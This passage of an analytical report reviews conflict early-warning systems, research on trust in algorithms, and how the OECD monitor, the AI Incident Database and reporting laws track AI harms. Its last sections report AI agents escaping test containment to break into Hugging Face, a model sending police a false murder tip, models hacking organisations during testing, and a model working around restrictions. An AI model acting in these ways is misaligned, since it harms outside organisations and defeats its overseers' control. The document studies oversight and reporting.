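Sean O'Brien, who ran the programme at DARPA, described its targets and results in 2010. *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data* (Schrodt, 2010) confirms that Lockheed Martin's models passed, though Schrodt's own work on the project was funded through Lockheed. In a DARPA chart that Schrodt later showed the State Department, the models beat the targets for rebellion, insurgency, and ethnic or religious violence, three of the five types.

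Schrodt also tried to forecast the same crises six months ahead with GDELT, a public database of news events. His results show how much the accuracy figure can hide:

| Crisis | Test period | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 2005–06 | 91% | 87% | 67% |
| International conflict | 2005–06 | 92% | 65% | 66% |
| Ethnic or religious violence | 2007–08 | 98% | 75% | 84% |
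| International conflict | 2007–08 | 95% | 92% | 64% |
| ICEWS target | 2005–06 | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Accuracy was well above the target in all four tests, but recall fell short of its target in three. In the last test, the model was 95% accurate but missed more than a third of the conflicts. Lockheed Martin's promotional page *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* claims forecast accuracy of over 90%, but those forecasts could also have missed many conflicts.

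ICEWS's precision figures look far better than PITF's 7%, mainly because its forecasting task was easier. PITF left out countries that were already in crisis. ICEWS forecast whether a country would be in crisis in a given period, so its score included correct forecasts that a long-running rebellion would continue.

### Libya and Syria

In 2011 *Wired* criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a blog post by one of the ICEWS teams, replied that the system had covered only Asia at the time. The reply was fair, but by then the same team had built a worldwide model whose results suggest that wider coverage would not have helped.

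*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) describes that model. The model estimated each country's monthly chance of civil conflict from clashes and threats reported in the news, the type of government, child mortality, the share of the population shut out of power, and trouble in neighbouring countries. On data the researchers had held back, it flagged 232 country-months at a threshold of 50%, and 199 of them had a conflict, a precision of 86%. It flagged 70% of all the country-months with conflict.

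Only four conflicts started during the test period, though, and the model gave these probabilities for the month in which each began:

| Country | Start of conflict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.037% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.044% |

Armed conflicts had occurred in both Senegal and Nigeria in the previous two decades. The model gave Libya odds of about 1 in 2,300 and Syria about 1 in 2,700, although the Syrian government had been shooting protesters for months. Both figures barely changed in the month after fighting began. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that the model did worse in these cases than its overall statistics suggested.

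The likely cause is that the model estimated a separate baseline for each country, which also made it so accurate elsewhere. The baselines let it learn that some countries are nearly always at war and others nearly always at peace. But a country with no conflict in the training data got a very low baseline, and a few months of bad news could not raise the predicted risk far enough.

The same article tested an older approach that did not depend on recent fighting, the model from James Fearon and David Laitin's 2003 study of the causes of civil war, which is among the most cited works in political science. When Ward and colleagues applied the model to 2000–2009 with a threshold of 10%, it predicted 15 of 40 onsets and raised 245 false alarms, a precision of 6%, close to PITF's. Fearon and Laitin meant to explain wars rather than forecast them, but the result shows how little a list of statistically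 significant causes helps an analyst who needs to know when a war will start.

### What became of ICEWS

In AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from about 2015, Lockheed's Mark Hoffman said that "various parts of the government" were using ICEWS. By then it had 100 models covering 177 countries and drew on 6,000 news sources. Unlike EMBERS, it did not use social media. According to the article, analysts using ICEWS had forecast a possible domestic political crisis in Paraguay three months before its president's surprise impeachment in June 2012.

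This is more plausible than the similar claim for EMBERS, which had not started issuing forecasts yet. But a system that rates 177 countries for five types of crisis makes 885 forecasts in each round. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would issue eight or nine false warnings per round. The article doesn't mention how many other countries were on the list with Paraguay, or describe anyone preparing for the impeachment as a result.

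In 2015 ICEWS became a "program of record", with its own place in the defence budget, and no longer depended on research money. The intelligence agencies' prediction market never reached that stage. A classified version of ICEWS became part of a Pentagon planning network, and there is little public information about it after that.

The event data were public for longer than the forecasts. Researchers could download them for free from 2015, and the files eventually covered 1996 to March 2023. Updates stopped for several months from late 2019 and ended permanently in April 2023. PITF, the older project, took over with a new dataset called POLECAT. Schrodt (2023), in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology*, explains that POLECAT replaces the dictionaries with language models of the generation before ChatGPT, trained on 250 to 500 examples of each type of event. He thought it produced too many false positives.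 It also went back only to 2018, because older news articles were expensive to license and coding one week of news took about 16 hours of computing. A forecaster who trains a model on both datasets therefore has to join records made by different methods, and could mistake an effect of the new software for a real change in events.

### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry forecast attacks on towns rather than crises in countries. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Thomas Spahr's 2024 article in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal. Spahr was a senior officer in the Kabul intelligence directorate that developed the system, so he was describing his own directorate's work.

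By 2019 the United States was withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and had fewer people and aircraft to watch for attacks on district and provincial centres. A small group of intelligence officers worked with private contractors on software to fill the gap. They trained it on records of past attacks and gave it unclassified data, including weather reports, news, social media and commercial satellite images. Some of the patterns it used were simple, such as attacks being more likely in warm, dry weather on nights with little moonlight.

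Spahr reports that Raven Sentry was about 70% accurate by October 2020, meaning that an attack followed about 70% of the warnings to which it gave its highest probability, between 80% and 100%. The software was therefore somewhat overconfident. Its precision was high compared with the other systems, but Afghanistan was at war, so attacks were common. The 70% also leaves out attacks that came without a top-level warning. A fair test would have to count those and compare the software with a simple rule, such as expecting attacks where they had happened the month before.

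The officers probably had more reason to trust their software than ICEWS users did. They worked directly with its developers and could see within days or weeks whether a warning had been right. Spahr judged that it performed about as well as human analysts and worked much faster. A false alarm also did little harm, because analysts mainly used warnings to decide where to look more closely with their other sources.

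The project ended in August 2021, when the last American troops left, which was too soon to show whether the Taliban would have adapted to it. Spahr expected future enemies to learn to deceive such systems.

### The hard problem

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh named this difficulty in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022). Forecasting is easy in a country that has just had a war, because another is likely. It is hard in a country that has long been at peace, where wars are rare and there is no recent violence to give a clue, but governments have the best chance of preventing these wars. Mueller and Rauh used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, and found that shifts in topics give some information about risk even in peaceful countries. They argue that prevention can be worthwhile despite many false alarms, because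 wars cost so much more than efforts to avoid them.

Schrodt's 2017 survey of the field came to a similar view of the difficulty. Most models, whatever their method, scored 0.80 to 0.85 on a common measure, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen country with a crisis above one without. Recent violence had a huge effect on the results, so the challenge was to forecast when conflicts start and stop.

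The clearest tests come from VIEWS, a forecasting project led by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Its first contest asked teams to forecast changes in battle deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. The organisers found that a combination of entries did better than the average entry, as with the CDC's flu forecasts.

The second contest, funded by Germany's foreign ministry, asked teams to forecast monthly battle deaths in every country from July 2024 to June 2025. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, teams had to submit by the end of June 2024 and the organisers stored the forecasts until the outcomes were known. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues also described the models in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), published before the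 results came in.

As in the CDC's flu contest, teams had to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. This matters most for peaceful countries, where the best single guess is nearly always zero deaths, because a team can still forecast a small chance of thousands.

Even so, the contest's main score barely rewards a good warning about a new war. The score, where lower is better, extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. Suppose a peaceful country has a 5% chance of a war that kills 1,000 people in a month. A team that always forecasts zero deaths scores 0 if peace holds and 1,000 if war breaks out, an average of 50. A team that knows the true risk scores 2.5 and 902.5, an average of 47.5. Knowing the risk exactly improves the average by only 5%, while a slightly better estimate of deaths in a large war such as Ukraine's could gain far more. A model can therefore win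 such a contest without being good at forecasting new wars, which prevention depends on, unless the organisers score countries at peace separately.

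## Why officials acted on some warnings and not on others

As with most of the other systems, the conflict models' forecasts are better documented in public than the responses to them. The table compares the seven cases. "Unknown" means that the public record has no information, so something may still have happened.

| Case | What it detected or forecast | Typical lead | False alarms | Strength of the evidence | Did anyone act? |
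|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHS (Singapore) | No publicly known warning | Unknown; two months claimed for SARS in a test on past data | Unknown | Weak | Unknown |
| GPHIN (Canada) | Outbreaks in the news, including Wuhan | Unknown; level with three other systems on Wuhan | Unknown | Strong on Wuhan, weak on general accuracy | Partly: leaders passed on the news within days but went on rating the risk as low |
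| EIOS (WHO) | Outbreaks in the news | About 11 to 20 days before the WHO's own notice, in a Korean trial | 76 articles per signal on a German board; share of false signals unknown | Moderate, mostly from its users | Some: South Korea shared 37 events through travel advice |
| Google Flu Trends and CDC forecasts | Flu and COVID-19 levels | One to two weeks before official figures (Google); up to four weeks ahead (CDC, flu) | Google too high in 100 of 108 weeks; CDC forecasts weak at turning points | Strong | Use by hospitals and officials unknown |
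| EMBERS | Protests, mainly in Latin America | 9.8 days before the first newspaper report | 13% of alerts, under loose rules | Strong | Some analysts used the alerts; no known decision |
| IARPA's tournament and the analysts' market | Answers to political questions | Varied by question | Not counted, because forecasts were probabilities | Strong | 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market; no known decision |
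| PITF, ICEWS and Raven Sentry | Instability, national crises, attacks on towns | Two years (PITF); unknown for Raven Sentry | 93% of warnings (PITF); about 30% of top-level warnings (Raven Sentry) | Moderate; weak for Raven Sentry | Analysts used Raven Sentry to decide where to look; otherwise unknown |

The public record doesn't connect a warning to an expensive decision, such as an evacuation, in any of the seven cases. Some systems led to more small responses than others, but the quality of the evidence for their accuracy doesn't explain the difference. IARPA's tournament had some of the best evidence of accuracy and almost no effect on intelligence reports. Raven Sentry's evidence comes mostly from one officer, yet analysts acted on its warnings as part of their ordinary work. Seven cases are too few to explain the difference, so research on how people respond to warnings in general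 is useful here.

### False alarms and trust

Tornado warnings are a good test of whether false alarms reduce trust, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three in four are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, an effect about as large as that of lead time. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to issue fewer false alarms.

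The survey evidence is less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) analysed surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the true average for their counties was about 87%. Their guesses did not correlate with their county's false alarm rate, and that rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

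The region provides only a weak test, however, because about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, leaving few counties with reliable warnings for comparison. An earlier national survey, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that people in counties with more false alarms took less action, although they couldn't estimate their county's record either. People may react to repeated false alarms without counting them, or the counties may differ in some other way.

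False alarms may also make people check a warning before they respond. In the south-eastern surveys, 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding what to do. A resident of Carnation, a small American town whose warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. Waiting can be fatal when a tornado is minutes away. Intelligence analysts normally respond to an alert by checking it, so the habit does much less harm in their work.

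A false alarm can damage the credibility of the official who raised it. In 1973 Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when the attack came. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts reports a colleague's account that the chief of staff, David Elazar, could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October because he had been wrong in May. Officials can also remember a false alarm for years. According to Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), many European officials still remembered in 2020 that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009.

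### Losing faith in software after a mistake

Statistical models usually forecast better than people do, but people often reject them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on why. In the first, 361 participants used real application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer after each one. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

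Across the experiments, participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had seen its mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. In the study, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards it, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%.

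The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Even in Dietvorst's experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than the human forecaster. So people may start with a fair amount of trust in an algorithm and lose it when they see errors, which users of early warning software often do.

Professionals may be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues also tested national security experts who make forecasts regularly, and found that they relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The main reason may be overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of machines. A researcher told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people in a fact-checking experiment underused an AI system's advice mainly because they overrated what they already knew. Such people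 would probably discount a colleague's advice too.

Some of this resistance can be overcome. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. A study of military AI, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), found that trust also varied with the stakes and the information shown on screen. EMBERS similarly let users trace each alert to its sources and choose how many alerts to receive, which may be why some analysts did use it.

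### Relying on software too much

The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested it on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

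The analysis covered rounds in which participants could check the answer for themselves. When the AI system was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. They treated AI and human advisers almost the same. The researchers suggest that military training explains the cadets' caution, but they did not test this. The gap may also reflect timing, since the public took part three years earlier, when fewer people had experience of AI.

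The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust far more common than over-reliance. But this figure is poor evidence of distrust because it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), whether or not the advice contradicted them.

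The experiment didn't test the kind of over-reliance that matters most for early warning, which is failing to act because the system raised no alert. The German officers who didn't notice that 16 of their news sources had gone silent were at risk of this, as was anyone using EMBERS while it was misreading Portuguese dates. An earlier review of automation bias in general, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If that also holds for missed alerts, users of a system that is nearly always right may be the least prepared when it misses something.

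### Who can act on a warning

Much of the older research on surprise attacks concerns officials, not software. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor argued that American officials had plenty of signals of a Japanese attack, but also a great deal of "noise", irrelevant or misleading information that looked just as important at the time. If noise is the main problem, better sorting should help, and most early warning software sorts information.

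Betts thought that major failures came mainly from leaders, who often heard correct estimates and dismissed them, rather than from analysts missing relevant data. He also doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would help much. For example, giving every view a strong advocate strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who is not an expert must still choose between them. Leaders also have little time. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could never read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

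Christoph Meyer and his colleagues put more of the responsibility on the people who warn. They studied warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and how three governments and three international organisations responded. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) argues that earlier researchers counted too many warnings. Most of the reports Meyer's team examined were either not labelled as warnings or so heavily hedged that a busy reader could miss the point.

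Meyer adds that senior officials receive warnings all the time, often with a request for money, so they consider what each warner stands to gain. The most effective warners were people the decision-makers already knew and trusted. It also helped to recommend something an official could do that day. He thinks Imperial College London's model of COVID-19 was influential partly because it showed how many people might die under each policy the government was considering.

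By these standards, most of the systems in the table produced poor warnings, even when the information was accurate. A PITF list ranked countries by risk without suggesting what to do about any of them. A GPHIN Alert was a link to a news article. Someone had to turn these into advice and take it to a person with the power to act, but often nobody had that job.

### Are warnings only clear in hindsight?

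Wohlstetter's argument is also a reason not to blame officials too quickly. Investigators start from a disaster and look back for the warnings that pointed to it. They seldom count the equally alarming warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

In PITF's test, the model gave advance warning of 18 crises, but it also issued 233 equally clear warnings about countries that stayed stable. Officials at the time had no way to tell the correct warnings from the false ones. Investigators looking into any of the 18 crises afterwards would have found a clear warning that officials had apparently ignored. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts the proposition that accurate signals always exist before a major intelligence failure. If so, finding one afterwards is weak evidence that anyone was negligent.

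Dismissing a warning is also usually the accurate choice. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and denied every prediction of war. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. His denials were almost always accurate, but they were useless to anyone who had to prepare for either world war.

Not every failure can be excused as obvious only in hindsight, though. It is fairer to judge officials by what they knew at the time and what a precaution would have cost. In the first days of January 2020, Canada would have found it hard to justify expensive measures against the Wuhan pneumonia. By the end of the month, the risk was serious enough to justify a cheap precaution such as ordering more protective equipment, even if the epidemic had later died out. Canada's response fell between clear success and complete failure, and *Beyond the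 Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues for judging all warnings on a spectrum between the two.

### Which explanation fits which case

A lack of authority, means or incentive to act is the explanation that fits the most cases. No office was responsible for the analysts' prediction market, and it kept a record of analysts' errors that some didn't want kept. IARPA set accuracy targets for EMBERS but none for its use. In Canada, no team clearly had the job of assessing an unknown disease. In Singapore, officials committed resources only when their bosses thought a project was relevant, though the public record doesn't show whether they ever received a warning from RAHS.

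Algorithm aversion explains less than one might expect, since most analysts ignored the market's forecasts even though they came from colleagues. Such aversion may have put off some potential users of EMBERS and ICEWS, but nobody seems to have published interviews with people who tried those systems and gave up.

Two cases partly fit the pattern of over-reliance. The public accepted Google's inflated flu estimates, and Canada's health agency accepted its own low ratings of the COVID-19 risk, even though other evidence contradicted them. Neither case quite matches the automation bias in the West Point experiment.

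The record shows no case in which recipients at first responded to alerts and then stopped because too many were false. The closest is GPHIN, where managers tightened the approval rule after complaints about premature Alerts, but the panel couldn't establish why they tightened it. PITF's false alarms probably limited its use because a warning that is usually wrong justifies little more than closer attention, not because recipients grew tired of them.

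Analysts who received Raven Sentry's warnings only had to check another source. They had the authority to do so, could do it at once, and lost little if the warning was wrong. South Korea's health agency could likewise issue travel advice on its own authority, with little to lose if the warning was wrong. For most other users of EIOS, too little is recorded to tell why they did or did not act.

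## Monitoring AI incidents through news and mandatory reports

The largest public record of harm from AI systems is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly high-income countries, opened in 2023. Its software scans news reports, so like GPHIN it can find little that journalists haven't covered. This limit is more serious for AI than for disease. An outbreak fills hospitals, so doctors, relatives and local reporters can all notice it, but when an AI system does something harmful, the only people with evidence may work for the company that runs it.

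The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

### From news story to database entry

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process the monitor has used since November 2024. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". It passes on only events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.

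Language models then sort the events. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The same models then read the individual articles about each event, and the label that most articles receive replaces the label based on the summary. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm, using three articles that the software picks from the highest-ranked outlets.

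In the last step, the software checks whether the monitor already lists the event. It finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and uses o3-mini to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days after it first appears. The OECD warns that later articles will probably be listed as a separate event, which is a problem for stories that develop over weeks.

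The OECD's description gives no precision or recall for this process, and nobody else appears to have published any. The OECD also doesn't verify the entries. Precision could be low even with good models, because real incidents are a small share of the events. If 10 of each day's 1,000 events were incidents or hazards, software with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nine of them along with about ten other events, so more than half of the new entries would be wrong.

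The OECD could measure its software's precision and recall more easily than the WHO can for EIOS, because Event Registry supplies a fixed list of events and the OECD can count the ones its models discarded. People would have to read a few hundred entries and a larger sample of the discarded events. This would measure only how well the software sorts news. Measuring the share of all incidents it finds would require a reference list that didn't come from newspapers. EMBERS lacked such a list too.

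Some of the labels are doubtful. Of 17 entries that the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists for 1 December 2026, the models labelled six as hazards. Five of the six are reports of warnings about a risk, from a former OpenAI researcher, Denmark's central bank, a British financial regulator, the credit rating agency Fitch and the Bangladeshi army. A warning about harm is not an event that could lead to harm, so these five entries stretch the OECD's definition of a hazard. The sixth is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Another entry combined a real breach of Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian breach also had its own entry.

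### Why a rising count doesn't show rising harm

In 2025 the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 entries a month, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media. The share of coverage grew for some themes, shrank for some, and rose and fell for others.

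The total has since grown faster. The OECD listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in mid-July 2026 and about 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of nearly 700 a month, though some of the increase may come from the OECD's continuing relabelling of older entries. Yet the OECD says on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Neither trend shows whether AI is doing more harm. The count depends on how many reporters cover AI, what their editors find interesting, and how many people use AI. If twice as many people use chatbots, about twice as many will come to harm even if the chatbots are no more dangerous than before. To work out a rate, the OECD would need a measure of use, such as hours or conversations, and the companies hold those figures. The volume of AI news is a poor substitute, because a month full of product launches lowers the share of incidents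 even if AI is just as harmful as before.

Counting entries also ignores the size of each incident. In early 2026 TIME cited an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A tracker might record all of those images as one incident, and a single fake photograph of an actress as another. A famous event can also produce many entries. The OECD's monitor has at least nine covering all or part of a single break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July.

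### A database that people edit

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 with support from the non-profit Partnership on AI, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors assign each report to a single incident. The database has one entry for the July break-in, with 12 reports attached and a dated account of who disclosed what.

This care limits the database's coverage. It gained 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to AI Index figures quoted by the security firm RockCyber. The OECD's monitor was adding about 330 a month, almost eleven times the rate. The editors' capacity also affects the trend. RockCyber notes that a dip in 2022 reflected a limit on collection, not fewer incidents, so some of the later growth may be the database catching up.

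Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 incidents affecting workers in the OECD's monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database. The gap is not a reliable measure of error in either tracker, because Ledford counted the incidents in different ways. The OECD count included every American entry from January 2023 to August 2024 that the software had tagged with "workers". The tag covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and engineers who build AI systems. About 35% of the 600 entries described threats of future harm rather than harm that had happened.

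The AI Incident Database had no such tag, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "scheduling", and found 126 matches. Ledford then read these and kept only the ones in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk at work. This excluded, for instance, stories about the management of AI companies.

So a machine guessed most of the 600, while one researcher judged the 57 under a strict rule. Without the future threats, the OECD figure would still be about 390. Nobody has checked how many of those would pass Ledford's rule, so the study doesn't establish which tracker is closer to the truth. But a policymaker could get a number ten times larger by choosing a different tracker. Ledford concluded that neither was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers, partly because news coverage probably over-represents some industries,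 such as entertainment.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table relies mainly on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* and the OECD's entries.

| Date (2026) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two OpenAI employees | They warn executives about security, and the executives ignore them, according to the *New York Times* |
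| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | The main break-in takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent |
| 20 July | OECD | Its monitor lists the event for the first time, without naming a developer |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It says the agents were its own |
| 28 July | Modal Labs | An executive says the agents also compromised one of its customers |
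| 26 August | METR | The independent evaluator publishes its investigation |

Hugging Face's own staff noticed the intrusion. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to detect it for days and that the FBI became involved. The OECD's monitor gave no early warning. Its first entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), came four days after Hugging Face had told the public and nine days after the main break-in began.

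Later entries added facts but also errors. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) wrongly dates the break-in to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. By September the OECD had another entry, which reported that the EU was investigating.

Outsiders learned much more once they could see OpenAI's own records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). News scanning could not have replaced that visit, but OpenAI had to agree to it.

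### Eighty-one days to a false tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Nobody in Philadelphia noticed the false tip, which ended up in the site's records as spam and never reached detectives. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it more than two months later. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after its model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic published its account two days later. It also notified the other government agencies its models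 had affected and briefed the White House.

The tip did little harm because the spam filter caught it. It led to no wasted investigation, complaint or news story, so a news scanner had nothing to find. Only Anthropic's records could connect the tip to an AI model.

Even a company that searches its records can miss things. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that a review of more than 141,000 test runs had found three cases in which its models had hacked other organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The false tip was twelve days old by then, and Anthropic had not yet discovered it. The announcement concerned hacking, and a false statement typed into a public form may not look like hacking.

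In both cases the news came from a company's announcement, as it often does. When the OECD launched the monitor, it said that incidents in the media were "only the tip of the iceberg". Governments have therefore begun to require companies to report incidents.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

The main duties to report AI incidents come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. "Frontier" models are the most powerful ones, which SB 53 defines by the computing power used to train them.

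| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, for a "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, police or another public safety body | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems such as hiring software, for a "serious incident" | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Due from 2 August 2026, but see below |
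| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |

It is uncertain when the high-risk reporting duty will take effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027 and for some to August 2028. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty will cover little.

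For general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for the reports that the Act requires without "undue delay". A company that signs the code agrees to send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company also agrees to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signing the code is voluntary, but the reporting duty in the Act is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

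New York and Illinois also have new laws that deal with incident reporting, and New York's sets a 72-hour deadline. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with SB 53.

### Would these laws have caught the two events?

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in falls outside the statute's definition of an incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The closest category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic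 risk.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that leaving out such events was a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

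The European code fits the break-in better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. It requires a first report within five days, and OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so the report would have been due no later than 26 July. However, some of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. The EU's investigation may settle whether the Act covers internal testing.

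None of the three duties clearly covers the false tip, since it injured nobody and did no serious damage. It is reasonable not to require a report about a single form, but Anthropic described most of the behaviour it disclosed in October as one pattern, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A regulator would want to know about such a pattern while its effects are still minor.

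Neither California nor the Commission appears to have published any report that a company filed under these laws, though companies may have filed some. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of those choices is how much to include in the summary.

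### What mandatory reports can and can't add

The case for mandatory reports is strong because in both events the developer had evidence that nobody else did. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion but could not identify whose agents were behind it, and in the Philadelphia case the developer was the only witness.

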